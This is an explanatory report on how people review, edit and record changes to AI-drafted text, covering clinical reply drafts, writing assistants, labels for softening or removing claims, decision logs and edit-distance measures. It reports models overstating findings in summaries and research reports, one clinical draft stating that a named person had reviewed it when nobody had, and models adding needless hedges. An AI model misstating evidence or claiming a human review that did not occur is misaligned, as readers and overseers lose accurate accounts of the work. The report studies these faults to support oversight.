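# Human oversight of AI-drafted text: keeping, softening, correcting, removing and recording what a model writes

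## How people come to edit text written by a model

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a computer program that learns patterns from a very large body of text and writes new text in reply to a request. Doctors use these models to answer patients, students to improve coursework, and office staff to prepare letters and reports. A person usually reads the model's wording before it is sent or submitted. AI-drafted text is text that a model writes first and a person then reviews. The reviewer is whoever decides what happens to the text, whether author, editor, doctor or official. Reviewers can keep a passage, soften it, correct it or remove it.

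Roughly a quarter of US workers used AI for writing and editing in the second quarter of 2026. *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (Kemp, 2026), written for the polling company Gallup, reports that 52% of workers used AI in their jobs and that 51% of those users turned to it for writing and editing, more than for any other purpose. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts anyone who used AI at work a few times a year or more as a user, so the figure shows how many people write with a model but very little about how much of their text comes from one.

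Lawmakers often treat human oversight as a safeguard. The European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk AI systems. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) define such oversight as supervision by at least one person, typically someone with the authority to influence the system's behavior or its effects. An editor working on a model's draft seems to fit that definition. But whether editors make the changes a draft needs depends partly on how the draft reaches them.

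### Who writes first

Sometimes the model drafts a text and a person approves it. Hospital messaging is a well-studied case. Patients write to their clinicians through an online portal, and the hospital's record software drafts an answer. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* counted 35 studies of such drafts published between 2023 and 2025. The live trials took place mainly in the inbox of Epic, a US maker of health-record software. In an early pilot at Stanford in the summer of 2023, described in *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024), clinicians saw two buttons beside each patient's message, one to start with the draft and one to start a blank reply.

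The university hospital in Groningen, in the Netherlands, adopted the same layout, which Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025) describe in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*. The software sorts an incoming message into one of four categories: general, results, medications or paperwork. Each category has its own prompt (written instructions), to which the software adds the message and selected items from the patient's chart, such as age, allergies and future appointments. OpenAI's GPT-4 then writes a complete reply. The doctor sees the message and the draft together and picks a starting point for the reply. The draft has to go through the doctor before it can reach the patient, an arrangement that the hospital's researchers call the "human in the loop" principle.

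One of their examples concerns a patient who had caught norovirus and was due to send in a stool sample. The two-sentence draft confirmed that the virus can remain in the stool for up to three weeks after the symptoms and advised waiting until that period was over. The doctor began with sympathy and repeated the three-week figure, but asked the patient to wait four weeks. The doctor also named the test (calprotectin, a marker of inflammation in the gut) and explained what they would consider if the result was high. Nothing in the draft looks wrong, but the doctor changed the advice because they knew what the sample was for.

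Other drafts need cutting. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* reproduces a 103-word draft about knee and elbow pain that included boilerplate about where to find test results. The physician replaced it with a 59-word reply. The draft already ended with a notice that a named person had reviewed and edited the message, though nobody had yet done so.

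In other cases, a person writes the draft and the model proposes changes. This may well be the more usual pattern in chat programs, since most writing requests to ChatGPT concern text that the user supplies, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) set up this arrangement in a university data science course for *Think Before You Accept*. Students had 20 minutes to write a short proposal for a data analysis. GPT-4.1 then returned eight suggestions for each proposal, all at once. Here and below, a suggestion is a change or passage that the model proposes and that takes effect only if a person accepts it.

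Four of the eight suggestions were sound and four were deliberately flawed, in matching pairs. In one pair, the sound suggestion offered a relevant theory to support the student's hypothesis, and the flawed one offered an invented or misapplied theory with references to works that do not exist. In another, the sound suggestion was to add useful detail about the student's data, and the flawed one was to use a data source unrelated to the task. The students chose which suggestions to apply, and the model rewrote their drafts accordingly. Tao and colleagues copied this layout from commercial assistants, which typically return a long itemised list and then offer to apply all of it at once. A student who accepts approves a description of each change and sees the actual wording only afterwards.

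People and models may also take turns writing. A report by several colleagues may pass between them and a model many times, until some passages have no single author. For *Collaborative Document Editing with Multiple Users and AI Agents*, Lehmann, Shauchenka and Buschek (2026) gave 14 teams (30 people) a shared editor for a week. Most participants came from universities, and they could bring their own writing project. The editor included AI agents, which were models with a role and instructions written by the team. A writer would select a passage, tag an agent in a comment and request, for example, the next paragraph. The agent's response appeared in the comment thread. A person could then add the response after the passage or replace the passage with it, edit it further, and click to approve it.

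The agents made suggestions in comments and never altered the document themselves. Lehmann and colleagues chose this design partly because earlier research had found that co-writers can take a direct edit as criticism, and partly to keep people in control. Teams accepted 136 suggestions that someone had asked for, but 48 of these were accepted by a colleague who had not made the request, so the person judging the text was often not the person who knew what it was meant to do.

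Word processors handle the same exchange with tracked changes. Anthropic's *Use Claude for Word* explains that when a model edits a Word document in this mode, the original text stays visible as a deletion and the new text as an insertion, and the reviewer accepts or rejects each revision. Anthropic advises reviewing every edit before accepting it. Turns can also be much shorter than a paragraph. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied an assistant that offered to continue the writer's sentence at the cursor whenever the writer paused for about two seconds.

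### What it costs to disagree

These layouts all let a person decide the final text, but they differ greatly in how much effort it takes to disagree with the model. A finished draft stands unless the reviewer acts. To correct it, the reviewer has to notice a fault and write something better, often under pressure. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues cite figures of up to 20 patient messages and 50 minutes in the inbox a day, with over a third of that time outside working hours. Discarding the draft takes one click, but the doctor then has to write the whole reply.

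The imbalance is easier to see with an itemised list. Tao and colleagues point out that accepting everything takes one click, while accepting part of the list takes a judgement and an action for every item. A student who disagrees with two of eight suggestions therefore does far more work than one who agrees with all eight or never reads them.

When an agent leaves a comment, the team's own text stays as it was unless someone acts on the comment. This protects the document from unwanted changes, but writers can miss sound corrections as easily as bad ones. When the agents in the shared editor commented throughout a document, some writers felt overwhelmed and ignored some of the comments. With tracked changes, the writer sees both wordings and decides on each revision. This seems the fairest demand on the writer's effort of all these methods, although Word also has a command that accepts every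 change at once.

The effort that editing takes affects a reviewer's control over the text as well as their convenience. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, separates a person's capability to intervene from how feasible it is to do so in a given situation. Feasibility depends on how often the person must step in, the time and mental effort each intervention takes, and the consequences of delay. On this account, two reviewers with the same editing rights can have quite different amounts of control if one handles three drafts a day and the other sixty.

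### When control is meaningful

Control over AI-drafted text is meaningful when the reviewer can change the text, knows enough to judge it, and actually judges it. All three are necessary, and the third is the hardest for an outsider to confirm.

The conditions used here draw on a more general account by Sterz and colleagues, a group from computer science, law, philosophy and psychology. They assume that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk, and argue that it works if and only if the overseer has causal power over the system or its effects, "epistemic access" (sufficient knowledge of the situation and what to do about it), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Causal power corresponds to being able to change the text, and epistemic access to knowing enough. Self-control and fitting intentions describe someone who is able and willing to do the job. The third condition used here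 is stricter in one respect, because it requires that the person actually judged this passage on this occasion.

Each condition can fail while the others hold. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", controls that only seem to make a difference, such as a stop button that does not work. An editor whose corrections vanish when the software regenerates the document has a pseudo-option. In their view, knowledge only needs to be sufficient for the purpose, not perfect. However, a student who doesn't know a theory cannot tell from the suggestion alone whether its references exist. A person with full power to change the text and good training may still not check it.

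The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), worries about that last failure in automated hiring, where the law depends on whether a human was meaningfully involved in a decision. In *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO asks for someone with the "authority, discretion and competence" to alter the outcome, and contrasts this with a person who applies the system's result without considering whether it was appropriate. In one of its cases, a manager sees every candidate's answers along with a red, amber or green score. The manager was trained to review all the scores, but studies the green candidates, glances at the red ones and rejects them. The ICO considers the red rejections solely automated decisions, even though a human clicked the button.

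The case concerns people's applications, but it is useful for thinking about prose too. In one afternoon, the same manager exercised control over some applications and none over others. A reviewer who reworks the opening of a draft and skims the rest is doing much the same thing, and a count of edits for the whole document would not show the difference between the two parts.

Reviewers' own reports are also an unreliable guide to whether they were in control. The writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed felt fully in charge because they could always edit the final text, and did not notice the model's influence on what they wrote. In the shared editor, where nothing entered the document without a person's approval, about a quarter of participants said they did not feel in control of the text. Feeling in control seems to depend on something other than being able to edit.

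### Automation bias and fluent prose

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, recounts that researchers first described it in aviation and later found it in medicine. People accept the machine's answer instead of looking for information themselves. This is partly laziness, but someone who has watched a system be right many times also has a reason to trust it, and checking takes time and usually finds no error. Experienced people are susceptible too. In an experiment that the review describes, very experienced radiologists rated only 45.5% of mammograms correctly when a supposed AI system suggested the wrong category, against 82.3% otherwise.

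People also sometimes override accurate output because they distrust the model or are too confident in themselves. Rejecting more output therefore doesn't make someone a better reviewer unless their decisions to accept or reject it match its quality.

When a person writes badly about something, the prose often shows it through an awkward sentence, a slightly wrong term or a paragraph that skips the hard part, and readers learn to slow down there. A language model can word an invented reference as smoothly as a real one, so readers lose that cue. Tao and colleagues suggest that polished, authoritative wording makes poor advice look credible. This is more a reasonable inference than an established result. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the link between fluent language and automation bias plausible, but found no study among those it identified that had tested it directly. Fluent text can also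 omit something without any sign of the gap. The norovirus draft read well, but nothing in it indicated that the doctor would want to mention a particular test.

People who accept all this still disagree about the remedy. Some think it is enough to give a competent person the final say and make them answerable for the text, because they will then judge it. Others think the tool and the model must change, because well-meaning people in a busy office will accept drafts without judging them if the interface makes agreeing almost effortless. Still others want a record of what the model proposed and what the reviewer did with it, so that someone else can inspect both. They differ over whether answerability makes people read more closely, whether an unread draft is the reader's fault or the designer's, and whether anyone can tell from the final text alone that a person judged it.

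## What "kept", "softened", "corrected" and "removed" mean

An outsider needs names for what reviewers do, and a test for when each action is right, to tell whether a reviewer changed a draft where it needed changing. The four labels apply to claims, and each test compares a claim with its source or with what the author knows first-hand.

- Keep the claim if the source or the author's own knowledge supports it as worded.
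- Soften it if they support only a weaker version.
- Correct it if they contradict a detail.
- Remove it if they give it no support.

The test should include what the author knows, because sources are often incomplete. The doctor who told the norovirus patient to wait four weeks knew what the stool sample was for, but someone who compared the reply only with the draft might have called the change a mistake. In an opinion piece, the author's view may be the only evidence.

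A sentence can contain several claims, so the labels work best on the smallest piece that a reviewer would change for a single reason. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026), a study of how doctors revise AI-drafted notes, calls such a change an "atomic edit".

The hardest distinction is between softening and removing. A claim that goes too far still has some support, and a reviewer can keep the supported part. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) similarly distinguishes overclaiming, which overstates the scope, exclusivity or certainty of a finding, from claims that nobody can verify against the evidence.

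These four labels are a working scheme, not a standard. Researchers classify edits according to what they want to learn. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims into kept, strengthened, weakened, scoped (limited to the tested settings), retracted and dropped. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses 11 codes, most of them for subjects such as medication or symptoms. For *Beemo* (Artemova, Lucas and colleagues, 2024), a collection of expert-edited model outputs, editors corrected facts, removed invented content and improved the style without a list of categories. The four labels here have a narrower purpose, which is to show whether an edit brought the text closer to what the evidence supports.

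### A worked example

Suppose a 12-month trial randomly assigned 120 patients to drug X or a placebo, 60 to each. Eighteen patients on X relapsed, compared with 27 on the placebo. A model summarises the trial report in one sentence: "The 12-month trial enrolled 240 patients, showed that X prevents relapse and found no side effects."

| Claim in the draft | What the source supports | Label |
|---|---|---|
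| The trial lasted 12 months | The same | Kept |
| It enrolled 240 patients | 120 patients | Corrected |
| X prevents relapse | Fewer relapses on X than on placebo, by an uncertain margin | Softened |
| It found no side effects | Nothing either way | Removed |

The claim that patients had no side effects has to be removed. The report doesn't mention any, but that isn't evidence that there were none, since perhaps nobody recorded them. A reviewer who had worked on the trial and knew that the team had looked for side effects and found none could keep the claim.

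The relapse rate was 30% on X and 45% on placebo, a difference of 15 percentage points. The standard error of that difference is the square root of (0.30 × 0.70 / 60) + (0.45 × 0.55 / 60), or about 8.7 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 17 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to 32 points. The data are compatible with a drug that prevents relapse in almost a third of patients and also with one that slightly increases relapses. The word "prevents" in the claim is also wrong because 18 people relapsed while taking X.

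After review, the sentence could read, "In a 12-month trial of 120 patients, fewer relapsed on X (18 of 60) than on placebo (27 of 60), but the difference was too uncertain to show that X reduces relapse."

Other softenings would be worse. "X may prevent relapse" is defensible, but it omits the numbers and doesn't indicate how weak the evidence is. "X is associated with fewer relapses" weakens the wrong part of the claim, because random assignment would justify causal language if the difference were clear. The problem is the small sample. "X does not prevent relapse" would be unsupported, like the original claim.

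### Ways to soften a claim

Softening takes more judgement than the other labels because the reviewer has to decide how much to weaken the claim, and in which respect. As a rough check, anyone who accepted the original claim should also be able to accept the softened one. Some edits that look like softening fail this check. Guo and colleagues give the example of a doctor who changed "epilepsy" to "refractory focal epilepsy". The new term covers fewer patients, but it is a stronger claim, because a patient can have epilepsy without having that kind.

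The most familiar way to soften a claim is to add a hedge, a word or phrase that lowers the writer's commitment to it. A booster, such as "definitely", raises that commitment. Rudkin (2026), in *From Writing Advice to Manuscript Governance*, draws on the linguist Ken Hyland's studies of hedges and boosters in research articles to argue that "may", "suggests" and "is associated with" can define a claim. An editor who deletes one of them to save space changes what the author asserts. Rudkin tests any phrase by asking "what exact evidence licences this wording?"

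An editor can also soften a claim that the model has already hedged, by replacing the hedge with a weaker one. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared 62,811 sections of AI-drafted medical notes with the versions that doctors signed. One of its illustrations adds a hedge, changing "has pneumonia" to "likely has pneumonia". When doctors swapped one hedge for another, the most common change was from "likely" to "possibly".

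A reviewer can also narrow the claim's scope. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 model-written summaries with the original abstracts and articles, looking for three ways in which a claim widens. A finding about particular patients becomes a "generic", a statement about a whole category with no number attached. A past-tense result moves into the present, as when "did not result in" more irregular heartbeats became "does not significantly increase" them. A description turns into advice, as when a finding that supported the use of the Mediterranean diet in patients who already had heart disease became a statement that the diet "should be considered". A reviewer can reverse these changes by restoring the group studied, the past tense and the finding without the advice.

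One of the original abstracts reported that two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The model's summary called dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. Adding "may be" would not fix this, because the doses, the 26 weeks and the comparison with placebo would still be missing. Peters and Chin-Yee point out that many of the overbroad summaries already contained words like "suggests" and "may".

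In Peters and Chin-Yee's sample, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26 to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt, though Claude models stayed close to the originals. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee compared the summaries with the original texts and did not check whether the broader claims might be true, so their figures count unfaithful summaries, which are not necessarily false.

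Those models are now old, but newer ones have the same fault when they write research reports. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) had a model score the reports' main conclusions against the documents they cited, from 1 (faithful) to 5. For each of the seven systems, on each of the four sets of questions, at least 22% of conclusions scored 3 or more, the level the paper treats as materially overstated. The share was about half for Claude Opus 5.5 and 85 to 93% for Gemini Deep Research. These figures probably include some false alarms, because a human annotator agreed with only 62% of the model's scores of 3 or more.

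One report claimed that a technique for training models on data held by separate institutions "fundamentally resolves" the problem of statistical differences between the data sets, but the cited evidence showed only that it reduces the problem. Other conclusions combined separate findings into a claim that nobody had tested. Each finding can be accurate, so a reviewer who checks the citations one by one may miss the error.

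Softening a causal claim to an association is right when researchers observed people without assigning them to a treatment. An abstract that Peters and Chin-Yee reproduce reports that weight-loss surgery "was associated with" fewer obesity-related cancers. People who have surgery may differ from those who don't in ways that also affect their risk of cancer, so the association alone doesn't justify writing "surgery prevents cancer". Making the same change in a summary of a large randomised trial with a clear result would understate the evidence.

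Attribution helps when the reviewer can confirm that someone made a claim but not that it is true. If the only source for "the software cuts errors by 40%" is the seller's brochure, the evidence supports only "the seller reports 40% fewer errors." Attributing an established fact is misleading because it makes the fact seem disputed, as in "Some doctors believe that smoking causes cancer."

Toning down emotion is softening only when the emotive word makes a claim. In "a devastating rise in relapses", "devastating" is a claim about severity, so if the source gives only a count, the reviewer should use the count. The word can stay if the author thinks the rise is devastating and the piece allows opinions.

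### Hedging what the evidence already supports

A reviewer can also soften too much. "The trial appears to have enrolled about 120 patients" adds doubt to a number that the source states outright. Such edits are tempting because the softened sentence is hard to fault, but they mislead readers about how much the evidence shows.

Recent models soften or retract claims when asked to check a text. Liao and colleagues took 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers that first appeared before ChatGPT and asked 12 models to revise them to hold up under peer review. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra softened 38% of the authors' claims and retracted nearly 8%, writing that the claim did not hold or that nobody had shown it. Claude Opus 5.5 softened 12% and retracted almost none. When asked only to polish the paragraphs, no model added more unsupported qualifications than the authors had used themselves.

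Two PhD students then checked a sample of changes against the full papers, using rewrites in which the models had tried to answer a reviewer's likely concerns. Of 60 added qualifications, both students judged 36 redundant, 16 warranted and 3 wrong. A redundant qualification told a careful reader nothing new, often because the paper had already limited the claim. Retractions, in which the model pulled back a claim it judged too strong, were warranted more often. Both students identified 18 of GPT-6 Astra's changes as retractions and judged 13 of them warranted. In one clear mistake, the model wrote that "authorship and length alone do not establish the degree of simplification" in summaries from the journal *eLife*, although the paper's readability scores confirmed that these summaries simplify more than others.

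In *CalBrief*, Fu, Kang and Zhao (2026) rated how well small collections of papers supported 96 conclusions. They did not mark a conclusion down merely because the evidence was narrow, as long as the wording stayed within what the studies had measured. By this rule, "Fewer patients relapsed on X in this trial" needs no "may", however small the trial.

The rule was hard to automate. Fu and colleagues' own rating procedure was far too cautious and matched the human ratings for only 3% of conclusions. Most of the shortfall appeared when they let models answer "uncertain" or "insufficient evidence" as well as "moderate" or "weak". The human raters could choose only "moderate" or "weak", so some of those cautious answers may have been reasonable. Still, a person with a "soften" button may also use it too readily.

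Rudkin's question applies to hedges as well as bold claims. A reviewer who cannot name a particular reason for doubt should remove the hedge. A fiction writer in *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2024) applied the same standard to the models' tendency to write "seemed to amplify", preferring "amplified" unless there was "some specific uncertainty or doubt".

Taking out a needless hedge makes a claim stronger, which none of the four labels specifically describes. This report counts it as a correction, because the draft was wrong about how strong the evidence is. Such edits are common in medicine. Zhou and colleagues studied note sections where doctors' rewording changed the level of certainty, and found that 3,440 became less certain and 2,516 more certain. The counts are rough, since their list of hedges includes everyday words such as "or" and "if". Nobody compared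 the notes with the patients' actual conditions, so the counts don't show which changes were right.

### Edits that fit the labels badly

Some edits soften and correct at once. If the draft had claimed that "X halves relapse", a reviewer might have written "X may cut relapse by a third". Relapse fell from 45% to 30%, so changing a half to a third corrects the figure, while "may" softens the claim. The simplest answer is to give the edit both labels, and Guo and colleagues allowed several codes for each edit. Labels that depend on a reader's judgement will always be somewhat inconsistent, however. Even after training, Guo's eight coders reached only moderate agreement (a kappa of 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

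Pure style edits change the wording but not the claim, so they need a separate note saying "style". Chakrabarty and colleagues paid 18 professional writers to edit 1,057 model-written paragraphs, mostly fiction, and sorted more than 8,000 edits into seven categories, including cliché, purple prose and awkward phrasing. None of the categories concerns truth. When three of the writers edited the same paragraphs, they often picked the same passages but categorized them differently. For example, all three objected to a description of numbers "glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle", two because it was a cliché and the third because it was unnecessary.

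An edit that looks stylistic can change a claim. Making the tenses consistent is ordinary copy-editing in a short story, but in a summary of a trial it can turn a result about 120 people into a statement about everyone. Shortening carries a similar risk if it removes words that limit the claim.

People also delete text that is well supported. Doctors interviewed for *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* complained that drafts were "too wordy and paragraphy" and cut repetition and minor detail. The label "removed" fits these deletions, but the test for removal does not explain them. Without a reason beside the label, a deletion for length looks the same as the deletion of an invented fact.

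Additions by the reviewer are a larger gap in these labels, because there is no draft wording to label. Jeong and colleagues estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes in a set of 30,000 patient visits contain at least one change that the model's inputs do not support. These changes may still be correct, since a doctor may have seen a new test result or spoken to a colleague. In Zhou and colleagues' data, doctors inserted about 166,000 sentences and reworded only about 53,000, although a heavily rewritten sentence counts as one deletion and one insertion. New sentences need the same check as the model's own, because a reviewer working from memory can also overstate a finding and may have nobody checking their work.

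### What the draft leaves out

All four labels apply only to what the model wrote, so they do not show what it left out. Suppose the trial report also stated that 14 patients had left the study early. A reviewer could label every claim in the model's summary correctly and still send out a text that doesn't mention those patients. Removing the claim about side effects creates another omission, because readers of the final version will not learn that the report does not mention side effects. If that matters to them, the reviewer has to add it.

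Omissions are also hard to notice. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts medical and dental notes from recorded conversations, explains that an error is visible in the text, but finding an omission means recognising what is absent. Citations do not solve this problem, because a claim can leave out an important condition even when every cited document supports it, as Singha Roy and colleagues note. The model may never have seen the condition. In their tests, GPT Luna 5.6 opened only 19% of the pages it cited and Claude Sonnet 5 only 2%, working mostly from search results.

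To find omissions, a reviewer has to start from the source and ask what a reader of the draft would need from it. Singha Roy and colleagues automated part of this work with one program that looks for evidence for each conclusion and another that looks for limits and counter-evidence. When the models revised their reports using the combined findings, their scores on expert-written marking criteria rose by 4.4 points for GPT Luna 5.6 and 12 points for Claude Sonnet 5. Revising without the findings raised scores by about one point or less. A person can look for omissions by reading the whole source before the draft, which takes much longer than checking only the sentences that seem doubtful.

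## Recording the decisions and measuring the edits

A finished text rarely shows what its reviewer did. A reader of the final sentence about drug X cannot tell that the draft gave twice the actual number of patients or made a claim about side effects. To find out, an outsider needs the reviewer's notes from the time or a copy of the draft to compare with the final version. Notes can explain why something changed, whereas a comparison takes none of the reviewer's time but only shows where the wording differs.

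### A log with a row for each claim

A decision log records what the model proposed, what the person did with it and why. Nine fields are enough for most drafts: an identifier for the passage, the model and its version, the model's wording, the final wording, the label, the reason, what the reviewer checked the claim against, the reviewer's name, and the time.

The table below shows the completed log for the four claims in the trial summary. The model ("Model A, version 2.1") and the reviewer ("R. Lind") are the same in every row, so they can go at the top of the page. The names and times are fictitious.

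| Passage | Model's wording | Final wording | Label | Reason | Checked against | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | "12-month trial" | "12-month trial" | Kept | Same length in the source | Trial report, methods | 10:02 |
| 1b | "enrolled 240 patients" | "of 120 patients" | Corrected | Two groups of 60 | Trial report, methods | 10:03 |
| 1c | "showed that X prevents relapse" | "fewer relapsed on X (18 of 60) than on placebo (27 of 60), but the difference was too uncertain to show that X reduces relapse" | Softened | 95% interval runs from about −2 to 32 points | Trial report, results; own calculation | 10:11 |
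| 1d | "found no side effects" | (none) | Removed | Source doesn't mention side effects | Whole trial report | 10:19 |

The last row may be the most useful, because the final text shows no trace of the deleted claim. Filling it in honestly is slow, since the reviewer has to read the whole report to confirm that it never mentions side effects. If the reviewer adds something, such as the 14 patients who left the study early, the log needs a row with the model's wording left blank.

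The reason column shows which deletions were only for length. The "checked against" entry matters most when the reviewer relied on information the model wasn't given, because someone comparing the two versions can't tell a new test result from a memory error. This also matters to software companies, which would like to train models on doctors' corrections. When Jeong and colleagues trained models on simulated edits without first filtering out those that the models' inputs did not support, the models produced more unsupported content.

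### Two published templates

Published templates tend to record decisions in units larger than a single claim. AI Usage Cards' *AI tools for research*, a template on a University of Göttingen website, has one row for each task a researcher does with AI. Its 13 fields include the tool, the version, the input, the output used and the place where the paper should disclose it. Two fields, "human review" and "changes made", cover all the reviewer's decisions. In the sample entry for language editing, the first author checked the edits against the original meaning and rejected one suggested claim. The entry doesn't include the claim or the reason for rejecting it. If the tool shaped the content, the researcher also saves the prompt and notes what they accepted, modified, rejected or left for follow-up. This level of detail is probably enough for the template's purpose of helping authors write an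 accurate disclosure for a journal.

*AI-Use Documentation Template* (Mendoza, 2026), a form for a business analytics course at New York University, has students record each meaningful exchange with a model in eleven fields. The decision field allows only four answers: accepted, modified, rejected, or used only to generate questions. In a separate table, students quote any output they rejected, corrected, limited or declined, and give the reason and the evidence. "Limited", the nearest equivalent to "softened", means that the student used the output in the work but stated a limit on its use.

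Mendoza compares a weak and a strong record of the same exchange, in which an assistant averaged the averages of two groups and reported an average order value of $105. The weak record's verification entry is "Checked it". The strong record includes the student's calculation, $660 divided by 8 orders, or $82.50, and notes that this figure replaced the assistant's. The strong record is about 120 words long, and the exchange lasted two minutes.

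A claim-by-claim log could borrow the prompt and the prediction from this form. The Göttingen template also keeps the prompt, but the nine fields above leave it out. Peters and Chin-Yee found that an instruction to avoid inaccuracies made broad conclusions more likely, so a later reader may want to know what the model was told. Mendoza's students write down the total or row count they expect before they look at the output, because a check devised afterwards is almost certain to pass. A reviewer of prose could similarly note the main result from the trial report before opening the draft.

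Logging every claim in its own row can be slow. Mendoza's shortest form has six lines and takes just under a minute to complete, so the log for a page of dense summary, which might contain thirty claims, could take half an hour. Mendoza suggests matching the detail of the record to the harm an unnoticed error would do. A syntax fix that changes no number gets one line, while a sentence that carries a finding gets a full entry and a clause-by-clause comparison, because "compression removes intervals and conditions first". The same approach seems right for prose, where reviewers can log the claims that someone will act on and save both versions of everything else.

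### Comparing two versions

Once both versions are saved, a program can compare them, starting by matching their sentences. Zhou and colleagues scored the similarity between sentences in each AI-drafted medical note and sentences in the version the doctor signed. Two sentences could form a pair if they scored at least 75. Pairs that scored 97 or more counted as unchanged, and lower-scoring pairs counted as replacements. Unmatched draft sentences counted as deletions, and unmatched final sentences counted as insertions. Within each replacement, the program then found the words the doctor had removed or added.

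The simplest measure from such a comparison is the edit rate, the share of AI drafts that a person changes at all before using them. If a clinic sends 200 replies that began as AI drafts and staff changed 150 of them, the edit rate is 75%. The edit rate counts an added comma the same as a complete rewrite. It also leaves out drafts that staff threw away, so a clinic that discards its worst drafts can have a lower edit rate than one that repairs them.

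The Levenshtein distance measures how much the text changed by counting the fewest single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one version into the other. Changing "Drug X prevents relapse." to "Drug X may prevent relapse." takes four insertions for "may" and its space and one deletion for the "s" in "prevents", so the distance is five.

Five edits change a larger share of a short sentence than of a long report, so researchers often convert the distance to a ratio. Counting spaces and full stops, the original sentence has 24 characters and the edited one has 27. Dividing the distance by the longer length and subtracting the result from 1 gives a Levenshtein ratio of 1 − 5/27, or about 0.81, where 1 means that the texts are identical. Dividing by the combined length of 51 instead gives about 0.90 for the same edit, so a published ratio is hard to interpret without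 its formula.

Neither the distance nor the ratio shows whether an edit softens a claim or is only cosmetic. The table compares four edits of "Drug X prevents relapse." Each ratio uses the length of the original or the edited sentence, whichever is longer.

| Edited sentence | Character edits | Ratio | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Drug X may prevent relapse." | 5 | 0.81 | Weaker |
| "X prevents relapse." | 5 | 0.79 | None |
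| "Medicine X prevents relapse." | 8 | 0.71 | None |
| "Drug X prevented relapse." | 2 | 0.92 | Narrower: the result of one trial |

The two cosmetic edits have the lowest ratios, while the change of tense, which limits the claim to what happened in the trial, barely lowers the ratio. Corrections can be even smaller. Changing 240 patients to 120 in the full 99-character draft sentence about the trial takes two edits and gives a ratio of 0.98. A program that treated sentences with ratios above 0.97 as unchanged would miss this correction.

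Edit distance is a reasonable measure of how much work the editor did. Chakrabarty and colleagues used it that way and found that professional writers changed more in paragraphs they had rated as worse, though the correlation was modest (−0.31). In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), an experiment on scientific abstracts, people who did not know an abstract's source made smaller edits on average to AI-written abstracts than to human-written ones. Editors with doctorates did the opposite. The distances can't show which group was right about how much editing the AI abstracts needed.

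Zhou and colleagues used a dictionary of hedges to try to measure whether an edit made the text more or less certain. Three of them labelled 536 terms as making a statement less certain (+1), more certain (−1) or neither (0). An edit's score is the total for the words the doctor added minus the total for the words the doctor removed. Adding "likely" to "has pneumonia" scores +1. In the reworded text, doctors added 10,381 hedging terms and removed 6,990.

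This is much closer to a measure of softening, but the scores don't distinguish strong hedges from weak ones. "Likely" scores +1, and "possibly" presumably does too, so the most common swap of one hedge for another counts as no change in certainty. The dictionary also misses claims that a reviewer softened without a hedge, for example by restoring the past tense or naming the group studied.

### Classifying edits by hand or by machine

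*Making Revisions Understandable* (2026), a survey of research on the intentions behind edits, reports that most studies still classify edits by hand because the intention is often implicit.

Chakrabarty and colleagues had writers develop the categories as well as apply them. Eight writers trained in creative writing first edited 200 model-written paragraphs and described each problem in their own words. They made about 1,600 edits and used 50 different descriptions, such as "fluff" and "show don't tell". Two of the researchers merged overlapping descriptions and kept a category only if at least four writers had contributed to it, which left seven. In the main study, 18 writers picked one of the seven for each of their own edits, so nobody had to guess at the intention behind an edit. The most common were awkward word choice and phrasing (28%), poor sentence structure (20%), unnecessary exposition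 (18%) and cliché (17%).

Jeong and colleagues had GPT-4o split the changes in 30,000 edited medical notes into single edits and tag each with the doctor's apparent intention. They used the resulting patterns and earlier studies to define five types of clinical edit: correcting a factual error, correcting an omission, condensing, adjusting how specific a statement is, and adjusting its level of confidence. This scheme is closer than the writers' categories to the four labels used here, and it covers omissions. However, GPT-4o inferred each intention from the text, and the doctor who made the edit might have given another reason.

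People sometimes confuse what an edit does with its purpose. *Re3* (2024), a scheme for analysing revisions, records an edit's scope, action and intent separately. Inserting "may" into a sentence is an addition at the word level and a modification at the sentence level, but in both cases the intent is to change the claim.

### Keystroke logs

A keystroke log records the order and timing of edits, which two saved versions cannot show. Queiroz Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing*, studied 869 logs containing 236,033 edits from the experiment on scientific abstracts. Participants revised either the original or AI-written versions of abstracts for 45 computer science papers, and had an incentive to get their revisions accepted by at least two reviewers.

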